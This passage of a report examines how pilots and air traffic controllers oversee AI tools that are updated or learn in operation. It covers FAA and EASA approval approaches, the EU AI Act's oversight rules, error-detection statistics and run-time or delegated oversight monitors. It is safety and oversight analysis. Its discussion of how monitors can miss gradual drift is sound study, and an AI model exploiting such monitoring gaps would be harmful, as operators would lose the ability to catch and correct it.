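Some of the requirements can be met in ways that create new problems. One is that the AI should be able to detect human errors and notify the user. The designers concluded that ISA meets this requirement because it keeps blinking when the controller makes a mistake. But ISA can identify mistakes only from its own calculations. If its arrival prediction is wrong and the controller is right, it may blink just as insistently, and a busy controller may defer to it.

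Kirwan applied the requirements to ISA and to two cockpit prototypes, which also used models trained beforehand. One, called FOCUS, helps a pilot flying alone recover from being startled by a sudden event such as a lightning strike. Startle can disrupt thinking for about 20 seconds. FOCUS detects it from signs such as breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It also tracks where the pilot is looking, compares this with where the emergency procedure requires him to look, and highlights the instrument he needs. He can switch it off once he feels in control again.

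Airline pilots tried FOCUS in two real-time simulations of a lightning strike. Overall, it helped startled pilots quickly regain control and an understanding of the situation. This supports the basic idea but doesn't establish how pilots would respond if FOCUS highlighted the wrong instrument. This matters because FOCUS acts when pilots are least able to question it. A safety assessment that used error-detection figures from calm pilots would probably be too optimistic.

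The other cockpit prototype, COMBI, helps a two-pilot crew find a new destination when weather closes both the planned airport and the alternate. The crew can take 12 to 15 minutes to decide because they have to consider fuel, runway length, maintenance contracts and how passengers will complete their journeys. COMBI calculates up to three options in under a minute, and the pilots can question its choices before selecting one.

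The saving of more than 11 minutes applies only to the calculation. If the crew spent five minutes checking the options, they would still save at least six. But if they had spent 12 minutes searching themselves, they would also have learned about the weather, the fuel and the airports they rejected. A crew that relied on COMBI might therefore know less about what to do next if its first choice became unavailable. A joint assessment would measure how fast the crew makes the first change of plan and how well they handle a second.

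The results for controller support come from the ISA simulation, in which controllers found ISA clear and reassuring but saw little gain in efficiency. The trials of the three prototypes give more evidence that people like the tools and can use them than that people can recognise when the tools are wrong.

### Following human performance after deployment

An assessment before approval can't show how people will behave after a year with the tool. Airlines and air traffic companies already have the safety management system that ICAO requires, a set of procedures for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls still work. Ziakkas, Bokas and Henneberry (2026) argue in *The Role of Safety Management Systems (SMS)* that these systems were developed for equipment that behaved predictably and must now also track how people's reliance on AI changes.

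Ziakkas and colleagues propose tracking how often people override the AI, how often human and AI decisions conflict, and whether the AI's confidence signals are unusual. These indicators could give warning before an incident. The proposal is based on a review of research and regulations, and they offer no data on how well the indicators work.

A fall in overrides might mean that the tool is making fewer errors, that the controller is catching a smaller share of them, or both. Both happen in the illustrative example, where overrides fall from 9 to 2.8 per 1,000 advisories if the controller overrides only the errors she notices. To measure both changes, the company needs its own count of unsafe advisories, including those that controllers accepted. Experienced staff could review a random sample of accepted advisories, or software could replay them using what the aircraft did next. The company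 would then see that errors had fallen by 60 per cent and overrides by 69 per cent. In a large enough sample, the steeper fall in overrides would show that the controller was catching a smaller share of errors.

Statistical tests can help detect drift in the tool, but the group of controllers using it can also change. As experienced controllers retire, more of their replacements will have always worked with ISA. Stroeve and colleagues expect that such controllers would have less experience to draw on when judging its advice. A frozen ISA could therefore become less safe over ten years even if its software and the traffic stayed the same. The FAA does not treat human–automation issues as AI issues by default, but a company would still have to monitor this one.

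The company would also have to measure fallback capacity, which is how much traffic controllers can handle without ISA. The director in the ISA study said that after an incident, the company would suspend the AI while it investigated and restore operations quickly, though probably at lower capacity. To do this safely, managers need to know the fallback capacity beforehand. Controllers in the hazard study proposed switching ISA off from time to time to keep up their skills. The company could also use these periods to check whether fallback capacity was falling. The director considered preventing skill loss the most pressing subject for research.

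Feedback may be collected too rarely for a tool that changes often. The director said the company collects feedback from controllers once a year and might do so more often when AI is first introduced. If the developers issued a new version every month, an annual survey would cover controllers' experience of twelve versions. The company would learn more by surveying controllers briefly after each update, especially if it asked for specific examples of strange advice.

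Ziakkas and colleagues also want company policy to state who has authority over decisions and how model updates are governed, so that authority does not pass to the AI by default. Training should include cases where the AI's advice is ambiguous or conflicts with other information.

Companies depend on staff to report odd behaviour by the tool, and the liability problem could discourage them. Kirwan describes the dilemma of a pilot or controller who might have to explain in court either why she followed faulty advice or why she rejected good advice. Aviation generally protects people who report honest mistakes. If controllers doubted that this protection covered decisions made with AI, they might report less, and the company would lose some of its best evidence about human performance. Kirwan recommends working through hypothetical court cases before a real accident, as do Stroeve and colleagues.

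### Costs and limits of joint assessment

Most of the methods used to assess ISA took little time. If everyone worked on every day listed, the whole assessment took 795 person-days, 720 of them for the simulation. A company could repeat the one-day methods after every update, but they rely largely on people's opinions about what controllers would notice. The simulation can measure what controllers notice, but it takes 90 days each time, which is too long to repeat for every monthly update.

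Small samples limit what even the simulation can show. Suppose each of the eight controllers had received one piece of wrong advice. If controllers really missed 30 per cent of such errors, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance that all eight noticed, so a perfect result would not rule out a miss rate that high. Giving each controller more wrong advice would produce more data, but it would also teach them to expect it.

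A team would need about 60 planted errors for each version to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a miss rate of 10 per cent from one of 30 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold. In the illustrative example, the improved tool makes one error in every 250 advisories. At that rate, with 20 advisories per simulator session, the team would need about 750 sessions to include 60 errors. If it planted an error in every session, it would need only 60 sessions, but controllers would be much more alert than they would be at work.

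Gathering evidence from real operations would take even longer. A company would need about 430,000 advisories from each version to detect the rise from 1.0 to 1.2 uncaught errors per 1,000 with the same confidence. At 100 advisories a day, that would take nearly 12 years per version.

The probability that a controller will miss an error depends on the error, the traffic, the time of day, the person and how reliable the tool has been lately. Kirwan points out that researchers can name complacency but can't yet predict when a given design will produce it. He suggests months-long simulations so that habits have time to form. These would be expensive, and few air traffic companies could spare controllers for that long.

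Stroeve and colleagues propose a computer model of runway operations that would simulate ISA, controllers and pilots many times, with random variation in how they perform. It could estimate how often rare combinations, such as a late clearance together with a wrong arrival prediction, lead to a runway incursion. They have not yet built the model for ISA, and it would need the probability that a controller misses an error as an input. If that probability is a guess, the model's estimate will be uncertain however many landings it simulates.

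A team could still use the calculation without knowing exactly what share of the tool's errors the controller misses. In the example, the tool with 4 errors per 1,000 is an improvement only if that share is below 25 per cent, so the team could hold back the update unless its evidence makes this likely. For a tool that learns in operation, the limit would keep changing. It would be 50 per cent if the tool's errors fell to 2 per 1,000, and 12.5 per cent if they rose to 8. The controller's own performance could also change before the team had finished measuring it.

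## What regulators require when a system learns in operation

NLR's researchers left learning in operation out of their framework, and the US and European regulators have so far largely left it out of their work too. Both regulators are developing ways to approve frozen systems, but neither has published a method for approving a system that changes its own behaviour in service. They differ more on who monitors a system after approval and whether its users should think of it as a teammate.

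### How the FAA approves a frozen system

The FAA expects its existing rules for aircraft equipment to work for frozen systems. The rules require a manufacturer to show that equipment does its intended job and that the effects of any failure are acceptable, whatever technology it uses. The engineering guidance that supports these rules is harder to apply. Engineers can trace each part of conventional code to a requirement for that part, and from there to a requirement for the whole aircraft, but they can't do this with a neural network because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

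For now, the FAA decides what evidence it needs project by project, in "issue papers". It wants the early projects to involve functions whose failure would have only minor effects, and it suggests gaining experience on small drones and experimental aircraft. In 2024 it planned to publish position papers on particular uses of AI in early 2026, but it gave no date for the advisory circulars that would set out settled policy. The FAA called the roadmap Version I and promised periodic updates, but it does not appear to have replaced that version.

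The FAA wants the effort of assuring each new version to be proportionate to the revision, but has not said how manufacturers should judge a revision's size. If the checks take six weeks and a manufacturer must finish one version before starting the next, it can issue at most eight versions a year, so pilots have to relearn the system at most eight times. The FAA's purpose is to keep untested software out of aircraft, but the delay also means that pilots' knowledge goes out of date less often. If better methods cut the checks to one week, pilots could face a new version every week.

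After approval, the system comes under the aircraft's continued operational safety programme. The FAA would handle drift through this programme, as it handles in-service problems with conventional equipment. For example, if an airline starts flying in conditions the designers never considered, the programme has to detect any loss of performance. Pilots will probably encounter the problem before anyone analysing fleet data does, but the roadmap does not cover how they should report it or be told about it.

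These arrangements concern aircraft. In air traffic control, the FAA both regulates safety and runs the service, and the roadmap leaves the wider use of AI to a separate FAA strategy. *How the FAA wants to use artificial intelligence* (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, May 2026) described a project in which three vendors were working on AI to reduce controllers' workload. One participant said the project did not focus on "safety critical functions". That may be true of each function alone, but a planning tool can still change how much traffic reaches a controller and when.

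### Approving the learning itself

The roadmap has two general ideas for a system that learns in operation. A company could build the safety checks into the environment where the system works, or make them part of the learning process. The FAA gives no examples. NASA's F-15 had something like the first, a floating limiter that could disengage the neural networks regardless of what they had learned. With the second, a system might test each proposed change on a set of stored cases and adopt it only if it passed. However, the system could keep passing those cases while getting worse at others.

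The FAA adds that learning systems may need new regulations, such as active monitoring of their performance or recurrent certification. It doesn't say what a company would monitor or how often a system would have to requalify. If a harmful change is equally likely on any day and only a yearly check can find it, it will stay in service for six months on average, compared with about two weeks if the check is monthly. Neither check would help with a controller like the X-15's, which could become dangerous within a single flight.

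Monitoring could catch a change much sooner, but only in something it measures. The FAA planned research on run-time monitors and on using a computer model of a system to track its performance in operation. One of its research questions is why a backup that can guarantee safety isn't the primary system. The backup in the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system couldn't be primary because it can only roll level and pull up. An airliner needs a backup that can continue to a landing, and if it has one, the manufacturer must explain what the learning system adds. Thompson and Welsh asked designers for much the same explanation after the X-15 accident.

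### What the FAA expects of pilots

The FAA wants human factors specialists to handle problems between people and automation under existing rules, unless AI introduces risks that other automation might not have. This makes sense for many frozen systems. A pilot can rely too much on an ordinary autopilot, and decades of research on that problem remain relevant when the software contains a neural network.

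Learning in operation seems to fall within the exception. A pilot who understands other automation can assume that it still works the same way unless told of a change. An existing US rule for large aeroplanes, section 25.1302, also requires equipment used by the crew to behave predictably and to let them intervene. A system that kept changing after approval would have to meet that requirement on every flight.

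The FAA also says pilots need a solid understanding of the automation's modes, operation and malfunctions. It gives user education as one reason for separating frozen systems from learning ones. An instructor can teach the modes of a frozen system from a manual. A manual for a learning system could describe what the system may change and by how much, but not how it will behave on a given day. The roadmap does not address whether that knowledge would count as a solid understanding. If it would not, the requirement on pilots would rule out some learning systems even after engineers had worked out how to assure them.

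### EASA's proposed rules

EASA has published several overlapping documents. Its concept papers set out non-binding objectives for companies planning AI systems. A notice of proposed amendment is a formal step towards new rules.

| Document | Date | What it covers | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Paper, Issue 2 | March 2024 | Machine learning at Levels 1 and 2 | Published, non-binding |
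| Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 | November 2025 | General specifications for Levels 1 and 2 | Consultation closed, EASA's replies pending |
| Concept Paper, Proposed Issue 3 | June 2026 | Adds Level 3 and further AI techniques | Consultation closed on 12 August |
| Second proposed amendment | Planned for 2026 | Applies the general framework to each part of aviation | Still to come |

The 2025 proposal excludes systems that learn in operation, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* from 120mAGL, a website about drone regulation. 120mAGL paraphrases the exclusion, so the final wording could be narrower or wider. The exclusion would fit the rest of EASA's approach, because learning assurance needs a final set of training data and a finished model, and a system that keeps learning has neither.

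According to the same summary, EASA's proposal also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic. A neural network with full control of an airliner would therefore fall outside the proposal even if it were frozen, so EASA has reasons for caution beyond continuous learning.

In June, EASA (2026) announced that proposed Issue 3 adds reinforcement learning. Developers can finish reinforcement learning before a system enters service, so the addition does not mean that EASA now accepts learning in operation. The announcement does not mention systems that continue reinforcement learning in service.

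EASA gives more attention than the FAA to what happens after approval. It suggests that authorities ask each applicant how it will detect worsening performance, drift in the data, misuse and unexpected behaviour. Proposed Issue 3 would also have companies continue their risk assessment long after a system enters service, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post that summarises the paper's foreword and introduction. According to the post, EASA accepts that nobody can check every behaviour of such a system, and asks companies to declare the conditions the system can handle and show that it performs well within them.

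When a tool's maker declares which conditions the tool covers, the operator has something stable to learn. If thunderstorms aren't covered, a controller knows to ignore the tool's advice during thunderstorms, whichever version is running. But she also needs to know how the tool behaves in the conditions it does cover, and that can change while the declaration stays the same.

Under the paper's proposals, a company could also run a system in "shadow operations" to collect real data, much as Project Bluebird plans to run an agent silently beside a controller. If the company shows that a system makes operations safer overall, EASA could reduce the required level of assurance by one step, except where a failure would be catastrophic. The argument for this is that certification has traditionally counted the harm a system might do but not the accidents it might prevent. But when a system is updated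 often, the benefit depends on how people use the current version, so a company that earned the reduction with one version should have to show that later versions still deserve it.

### Training and overriding

At Levels 1 and 2, the person can reject the system's advice or override its actions. EASA's requirements cover much more than this ability. Its 2024 concept paper has separate sections on explaining the system's output to users, managing errors and failures, and staff competence. In slides that ICAO published, EASA lists the risk of de-skilling among the matters a company should assess, and includes a duty to adapt training to AI.

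These objectives still have to become duties for airlines and air traffic companies. The terms of reference for EASA's rulemaking include the regulations on aircrew and on air traffic controller licensing among those affected. Those regulations would be the natural place to set how much training a pilot or controller needs after an update. The second proposed amendment will cover the individual parts of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that this amendment would follow in 2026, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, written during the agency's AI conference that September, described it as still to come.

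Without those rules, an airline receiving a new version has little guidance on whether its pilots need an email, a briefing or a simulator session. It could reasonably decide based on what the pilots would have to do differently. A version that runs faster but gives the same advice might need no training, while a small code change that makes an aircraft turn later might need a simulator session.

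### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act, a general law adopted in 2024, deals with systems that keep learning. Its strictest technical requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components.

Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret the output, and stay aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system safely. The X-15's pilot was able to switch off the MH-96 but had no way of telling that he needed to.

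A factory robot can stop safely where it stands, but an aircraft has to keep flying, and a controller's traffic keeps moving when her tool stops working. A safe stop in aviation therefore requires a simpler control system, or a person with enough spare capacity, to take over.

Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's output affects the data it later learns from. If a high-risk system keeps learning in service, its developer must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will affect later inputs, and must mitigate any loops that remain. The hypothetical conflict tool that learned to stop suggesting short turns was in such a loop.

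But its developer might argue that the advice was never biased, since every suggestion was safe and the controller preferred the wide turns. The rule would help most if regulators counted a steady loss of efficiency or variety as bias. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover a frozen tool that its maker retrains every two weeks on the same acceptances.

Article 43 requires a new assessment when a system that has passed its original assessment is substantially modified. For a system that continues to learn, however, changes do not count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the original assessment. In effect, the assessor approves a range of changes instead of a single version.

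How well this protects the operator depends on what the range describes. In the earlier example, the system could act alone when its confidence was at least 95 per cent, and learning raised the share of cases it handled alone from 20 to 70 per cent. If the documentation specified only the 95 per cent rule, that whole rise might count as a change determined in advance. If it also limited the share to 30 per cent, the system would need a new assessment before exceeding that limit, and someone would have to consider how the change affected the controller's job.

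Aviation has its own approval system, so most of the Act applies to it indirectly. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main law on aviation safety, so that the authorities must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when they write aviation rules on AI safety components. EASA issued its 2025 proposal in response to those requirements, which are in Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act (Articles 8 to 15). That section includes the articles on human oversight and feedback loops but not Article 43.

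The manufacturer of an aircraft system therefore can't rely on Article 43 to avoid a new aviation approval. EASA would have to write a similar rule of its own. A good argument for such a rule is that a range of permitted changes would give assessors something definite to test and instructors something definite to teach. But several small changes, each within its range, could combine into behaviour that nobody had tested. If the 2025 proposal does exclude learning in operation, EASA has no immediate need for the rule.

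### Oversight from a distance, or by another machine

At Level 3, an AI system may have a remote human supervisor or none. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes Proposed Issue 3's arrangement for each case. Under remote oversight, a person steps in only when the system sends an alert. Under delegated oversight, an independent "operational oversight system" replaces the human supervisor. EASA designed both arrangements to satisfy Article 14.

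A remote supervisor needs an alert early enough to understand the situation, and she may be overseeing several aircraft. Suppose she oversees ten, each sends an alert once in 50 flight hours, and each alert takes her five minutes to handle. If the alerts are independent, the chance of another arriving while she is busy is about 1.5 per cent. But ten aircraft with the same software version may all have trouble with the same line of storms, and then she could receive ten alerts almost at once.

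Learning in operation would change this risk but might not reduce it. If each aircraft learned separately, the ten would be less likely to fail in the same way at the same time. But the supervisor would then have ten slightly different systems to understand, and she could infer less about the others from an alert on one.

Delegated oversight resembles the run-time monitors on the X-62A, but without a safety pilot. The designers of the Have Leash test left some hazards to the safety pilot because they couldn't express them as strict limits. With delegated oversight, designers would have to find a way to specify those hazards or accept that nothing covers them. The oversight system would presumably have to stay frozen, because if it learned from the system it was monitoring, it could come to treat a gradual decline as normal.

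Article 14 also raises a legal question, because it refers to oversight by "natural persons" (human beings) while the system is in use. An independent machine does not qualify, however carefully it imitates a person. EASA has some flexibility, since it can point out that Article 14 adjusts oversight to a system's risks and degree of autonomy, and that Article 108 requires aviation's rule-makers to take the Act into account without copying it word for word. Having a person who can see what the oversight system is doing and stop the operation would fit the text of Article 14 fairly well, but having one who only reads a report the next day would be much harder to reconcile with it.

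### Teammate or equipment

EASA's 2024 concept paper calls Level 2 "human-AI teaming" and refers to the challenge of "managing shared operational authority". One of its examples is Proxima, a hypothetical AI system that works in a team with a pilot. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* explains that, in the later version, EASA distinguishes a system that helps a person reach their own goal from one that shares the person's goal and understanding of the situation and communicates about both.

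The FAA rejects describing AI as a person. In its roadmap, it states that "AI cannot be a copilot", though AI can perform autopilot functions, and that AI cannot be part of crew resource management, the methods crews use to work together. The FAA thinks that describing software as a person makes it less clear who is responsible for safety. It also fears that pilots will expect the software to fail as a person would, when its failures are notably different.

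Some of this disagreement is about terminology. EASA still considers the human predominantly responsible at Level 2, and it does not propose to hold software accountable for an accident. The FAA agrees that automation can change a crew's duties. Much of what EASA asks of a teammate could also be required of a tool, such as displaying its plan, indicating its uncertainty and warning the pilot before it acts.

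EASA's term "teaming" is useful because it directs designers' attention to the information the device and the person need about each other, whereas "equipment" may lead them to think that their job ends when the device works. Several problems in the assessment of the ISA runway tool were problems of coordination, such as a controller not noticing that the tool had changed the sequence.

For a system that learns in operation, however, the FAA has the better argument. People know roughly how a colleague learns. A junior controller who gets better at handling conflicts in clear weather doesn't usually get worse near storms at the same time, and if she has changed her technique, she can say so and explain why. A learning system can improve on average while getting worse in one situation, as the hypothetical conflict tool did in the first section, and it has no general awareness that it has changed.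 An operator who thinks of it as a colleague gaining experience tends to expect steady improvement and may stop checking the cases that matter most.

The FAA cites no experiment in which pilots relied on a system more because someone had called it a teammate, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Avoiding the word would not remove the problem, because "learning" also suggests that the system is getting better, and a voice interface that talks like a copilot would probably influence a pilot more than a regulator's choice of terms.

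### What pilots' associations want

Two pilots' associations, the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), are closer to the FAA on authority in their joint position, *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. They want an AI system to have no more authority or liability than any other aircraft system. They worry that a pilot who shared decisions with AI might choose the action that was easiest to defend afterwards instead of the best one.

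Their main demand, which is stricter than either regulator's, is that AI should only offer a pilot options, with the reasons for them and the level of confidence in each. The pilot would choose one, or none, and start any action. This would exclude much of EASA's Level 2, where the system can act by itself while a person oversees it. They also say pilots must be able to override any automation that takes input from AI.

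Taken literally, the demand would also exclude ACAS X, the collision avoidance system developed with machine learning, because it gives the pilot a single instruction. In an imminent collision, the crew doesn't have time to compare options and confidence levels. The demand is much more convincing for slower decisions, such as choosing a new destination, where the pilot has time to compare alternatives and may have information the system lacks. A rule that allowed single instructions only in emergencies, and only from frozen and thoroughly tested systems, would address most of the associations' concerns.

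They accept "iterative improvement" as long as companies monitor AI as closely as other safety-critical systems, and they do not explicitly oppose learning in operation, but several of their conditions would restrict it. They consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for aircraft and air traffic control. They also want investigators to be able to reconstruct exactly what a system showed a person at any time.

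Investigators can reproduce a frozen system's behavior by loading the same version and feeding it the recorded data. A learning system may have changed by the time they examine it. NASA's F-15 controller updated its weights 80 times a second, though it had so few weights that a recorder could have stored them all. For a large neural network, the company might have to save the starting version and all the data the network learned from, then repeat the learning up to the moment in question. This works only if the learning gives the same result each time.

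The associations' position on data could have an even greater effect. Pilots let their airlines record flight data on the understanding that it will stay confidential and be used only for safety monitoring and investigation. ECA and IFALPA want such data to be used for AI only with the collective consent of the professionals who produce it, and want those professionals to share in its commercial value. A system that learned from pilots' actions would use this kind of data on every flight. If crews at some airlines consented and others refused, the system would learn the habits of those who consented and might suit the rest less well.

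Regulators also want companies to record people's everyday work without interfering with it, even indirectly. That would be hard with a system whose users know it learns from their responses.

The associations ask that air traffic controllers be able to audit, adjust and challenge AI outputs. A controller can challenge a single suggestion fairly easily by declining it and doing something else. Auditing a tool that has changed over several months requires records and time away from live traffic, and controllers would need their employer to provide both.

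## What the operator must be able to see and do

Regulators and pilots' associations disagree about how much an AI system should do by itself, but they all expect somebody to monitor it and step in when it goes wrong. When the system changes, that person must notice the change, understand what it means for her work, have enough time to act, and be able to carry on if she switches the system off. Meeting only some of these needs may not help her. A controller might spot a fault at once and know what to do about it, but switching the system off won't help much if she has more aircraft than she can handle alone.

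Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, present a general framework for human oversight of AI and apply it to air traffic control. They warn that poor oversight arrangements can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to prevent it. In their account, monitoring works only if the person receives the right information, notices it and interprets it correctly. To intervene, the person needs authority, skill and an action that is workable at that moment.

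### Noticing a change

Suppose a tool's errors double from 1 to 2 per 1,000 advisories, and a controller sees 200 advisories a shift. Over five shifts, she should expect one error before the change and two after it. Even without the change, she would see two or more errors in about a quarter of five-shift weeks, so she can conclude very little from two errors in one week.

A standard formula, the normal approximation, gives the number of advisories she would need to check:

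n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

Here p₀ is the old error rate (0.001) and p₁ is the new one (0.002). The value 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 per cent, and 0.842 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling. The formula gives about 8,000 advisories, or 40 shifts. Over that time she should expect 8 errors at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and she would raise the alarm at about 13 errors.

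At 20 shifts a month, this takes two months. If the company updates the tool every month, her evidence will come from at least two versions. She would also have to recognise every error, and the joint analysis of the arrival-sequencing tool showed why she might not. If she missed 30 per cent of errors both before and after the change, she would need about 57 shifts.

A centre with 50 controllers would collect 10,000 advisories a day, enough to detect the doubling within a day. Judging whether each advisory was right would still take 133 hours for 8,000 advisories, at one minute each, so software would probably have to do most of the checking and pass the doubtful cases to experienced controllers. Only the provider (the organisation that runs the air traffic service) can do this. It can't reasonably expect controllers to notice a small change in the overall error rate.

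Large changes in particular situations can be easier to detect. The controller in the first section could notice within a week that her tool's advice near storms had become much worse, even though a central display of only the overall score would show an improvement. By the same formula, detecting a change that large takes only about ten storm conflicts, although the approximation is rough for such small numbers.

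The controller also knows things that the central records may leave out, for example that a suggestion was sound but came too late to use. The provider could give her a button that marks an advisory as odd and saves the traffic situation with it. Three marks from one controller prove little, but thirty from ten controllers, all involving traffic near storms, would give engineers a good reason to investigate. In Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example, experienced controllers look for such common themes across sectors.

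Combining everyone's data works only if everyone has the same tool. Suppose 50 sectors each have a copy that learns separately, and errors double in one of them. The average rises from 1 to 1.02 errors per 1,000 advisories, which nobody would notice. The provider would have to monitor each copy separately. With three shifts a day, a single sector would need nearly two weeks to produce 8,000 advisories, and its copy would keep changing during that time.

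People can overlook changes even when they are looking for them. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing a digital controller, an AI system that would instruct some aircraft in a sector while a person handled the others. Böhm, Meier and colleagues tested two displays for it with four controllers and six other air traffic experts (*Design and positioning of an HMI for cooperative working*). Participants looked at a still image of traffic, heard a tone, dealt with a request from the digital controller on a second display, and then looked back to find what had changed in the image.

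The participants found 63 per cent of the changes with one display and 67 per cent with the other. They did best when the request concerned a conflict (88 and 100 per cent) and worst when it concerned a routine change of route (38 and 56 per cent). Böhm and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of change they made to the images. The test was small, and the changes were in the traffic, not in the digital controller. But the participants knew that a change was coming and when to look for it, which a controller whose tool changes gradually over a month does not.

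### Understanding what changed

Some controllers do not know what AI they are working with, so a notice about a new version would mean little to them. Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg, surveyed controllers from South Africa, the United States, Canada, Europe, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the United Arab Emirates for her doctoral research. In an article carried by allAfrica, she reports that they did not trust AI to do their work, and that none of them knew how their own operations already used it.

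A change notice should describe the change in terms of the controller's work. She cannot act on a phrase like "performance improvements". In the storm example, a useful notice would state that advice near storms is now good in 60 per cent of cases, down from 90, and that she should work out her own solution there. The engineers can write this only if they have tested the advice near storms separately.

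Providers also have to limit the number of notices. A controller with five tools, each updated every two weeks, would receive 130 notices a year and would probably stop reading them carefully. The provider could put most of them in a file she can consult, and interrupt her only for changes that affect what she should do.

A tool that learns in operation changes without a release date, so the provider could test it every night on the same 500 stored conflicts to decide when to issue a notice. The provider would have to compare each night's answers with those the tool gave when controllers were last briefed, because a comparison with the previous night could hide gradual change. If two answers changed each night, as many as 120 of the 500 could be different after 60 nights. A controller returning from three weeks of leave needs a comparison with the day she left. The test would still miss changes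 in how the tool handles situations that the stored conflicts don't include.

A version number on the display helps engineers match a controller's report to the right software. The controller can see from it that something has changed, but not what. A message such as "changed since your last shift", with a link to a short description, would probably be more useful, and could also work for a tool that learns in operation.

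DLR's displays instead show what the system intends to do next. One of the two that Böhm and colleagues tested copies the radar picture and adds a short text about the problem and the digital controller's planned action. *User Centered Interface Design for Human Autonomy Teaming in Air Traffic Control* (Tyburzy, Renkhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports that working controllers from Germany and Austria found another prototype easier to use than earlier designs. A controller might work out from an unfamiliar plan that the system has changed, but she would have to remember how it used to plan.

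Briefings let controllers ask questions, and simulator practice gives them experience of rare situations. A controller could work through ten storm conflicts in one simulator session instead of over a week at work, and so learn how the tool behaves near storms before she has to depend on it.

*Training Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence (AI) Teaming in Aviation* (Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry, 2026) proposes that pilots practise with AI that behaves ambiguously, in scenarios with no clear right answer. Instructors would assess whether a crew recognises its own confusion, says so aloud and acts in time to restore a shared understanding. This could suit a changing system because pilots would learn how to respond to unfamiliar behaviour instead of memorising how one version works. But Ziakkas and colleagues did not test any pilots. There also appears to be no published trial that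 compares change notices, version displays or briefings to see which helps people supervise an AI system that has changed. The case for all of them currently rests on common sense and experience with other equipment.

### Having time to act

Suppose two aircraft 30 nautical miles apart are flying directly towards each other at the same height, each at 450 knots. The minimum separation is 5 nautical miles, so they will lose separation after closing 25 miles, which takes 100 seconds at their combined speed of 900 knots. An AI system should have dealt with the conflict earlier but hasn't, and the controller has to take over.

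| Step | Seconds | Running total | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system alerts her | 0 | 0 | Assumed: the alert comes at exactly 30 miles |
| She deals with the system's request | 19 | 19 | Böhm and colleagues |
| She finds what has changed in the traffic | 14 | 33 | Böhm and colleagues |
| She gives an instruction and the pilot reads it back | 10 | 43 | Assumed |
| The pilot responds and the aircraft starts to turn | 10 | 53 | Assumed |

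The usable time is shorter than the 47 seconds this appears to leave, because the aircraft also needs time to move out of the way. When two aircraft meet head-on at equal speeds and one turns through an angle θ, their closest distance is d × sin(θ/2), where d is the distance between them when it turns. After 53 seconds they are 16.75 miles apart. A 30-degree turn then brings them within about 4.3 miles of each other, so they lose separation without colliding. To keep 5 miles apart, the aircraft would have had to make this turn by the 43rd second. The formula also assumes that the aircraft turns instantly, whereas a real turn takes time.

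The controller still has other choices. A 60-degree turn would be enough, or she could turn both aircraft 30 degrees to the right. An aircraft that descends at 2,000 feet a minute takes 30 seconds to lose 1,000 feet, so it could start its descent as late as the 70th second. But she has to choose the right option quickly, and she can no longer use the gentle turn she would normally use.

The two measured times are probably optimistic. They are averages, so some people took longer, and the participants were looking at still images with no other traffic to manage. They also missed about a third of the changes. In practice, though, a controller would often recognise a conflict without first looking for a change, which would save time. She shouldn't spend any of the 100 seconds working out why the system failed, because engineers can do that after she has separated the aircraft.

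Most conflicts leave much more time than this, because controllers and their tools usually deal with them minutes ahead. Learning could reduce that margin without causing a single loss of separation. For example, a system that initially turns aircraft six minutes before a conflict may learn to wait until three minutes before, because this gives shorter detours. If it ever failed to act, the controller would then discover this with half the time left. The provider could prevent this by requiring the system to act or hand the conflict back by a set time. As with the run-time monitors on the X-62A, the system must not be able to change the limit by learning.

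In aircraft safety assessments, analysts have to describe how they expect the crew to respond to each failure. Neogi, Graydon and colleagues point out in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the industry has no well-established guidance for checking those expectations. After the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, aviation authorities asked two standards committees to address the problem. Past experience is a poor guide when automation gives pilots a new role, so analysts need new evidence of how quickly pilots respond, such as from simulator trials. If the system keeps changing, response times measured with one version may not apply to the next.

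### How much traffic a person and a digital controller can handle

The fourth need, carrying on without the system, depends on how much work people have come to share with it. DLR studied shared work in LOKI, a four-year project on how pilots and controllers can work with AI. The project's digital controller, DIRC, does some tasks independently and agrees with the human controller on how to divide the work. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that in simulations the two handled up to 25 per cent more traffic than a sector's current maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes trials with European controllers at up to 125 per cent of declared capacity, and calls the result safe and efficient.

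These brief announcements do not give the number of controllers who took part, how long they worked at that level or how often DIRC made mistakes. "Up to" means that 25 per cent is the best result, not the typical one. The figure makes it plausible that a digital controller can raise capacity, but it does not show what happens when the digital controller stops working.

DIRC would change through version updates rather than by learning in operation. *The Automation Evolves* (Gerdes, Jameel and colleagues, 2022) describes a design made of separate software modules. Engineers would retrain the machine learning models on new data and periodically replace the modules that contain them, without altering the others.

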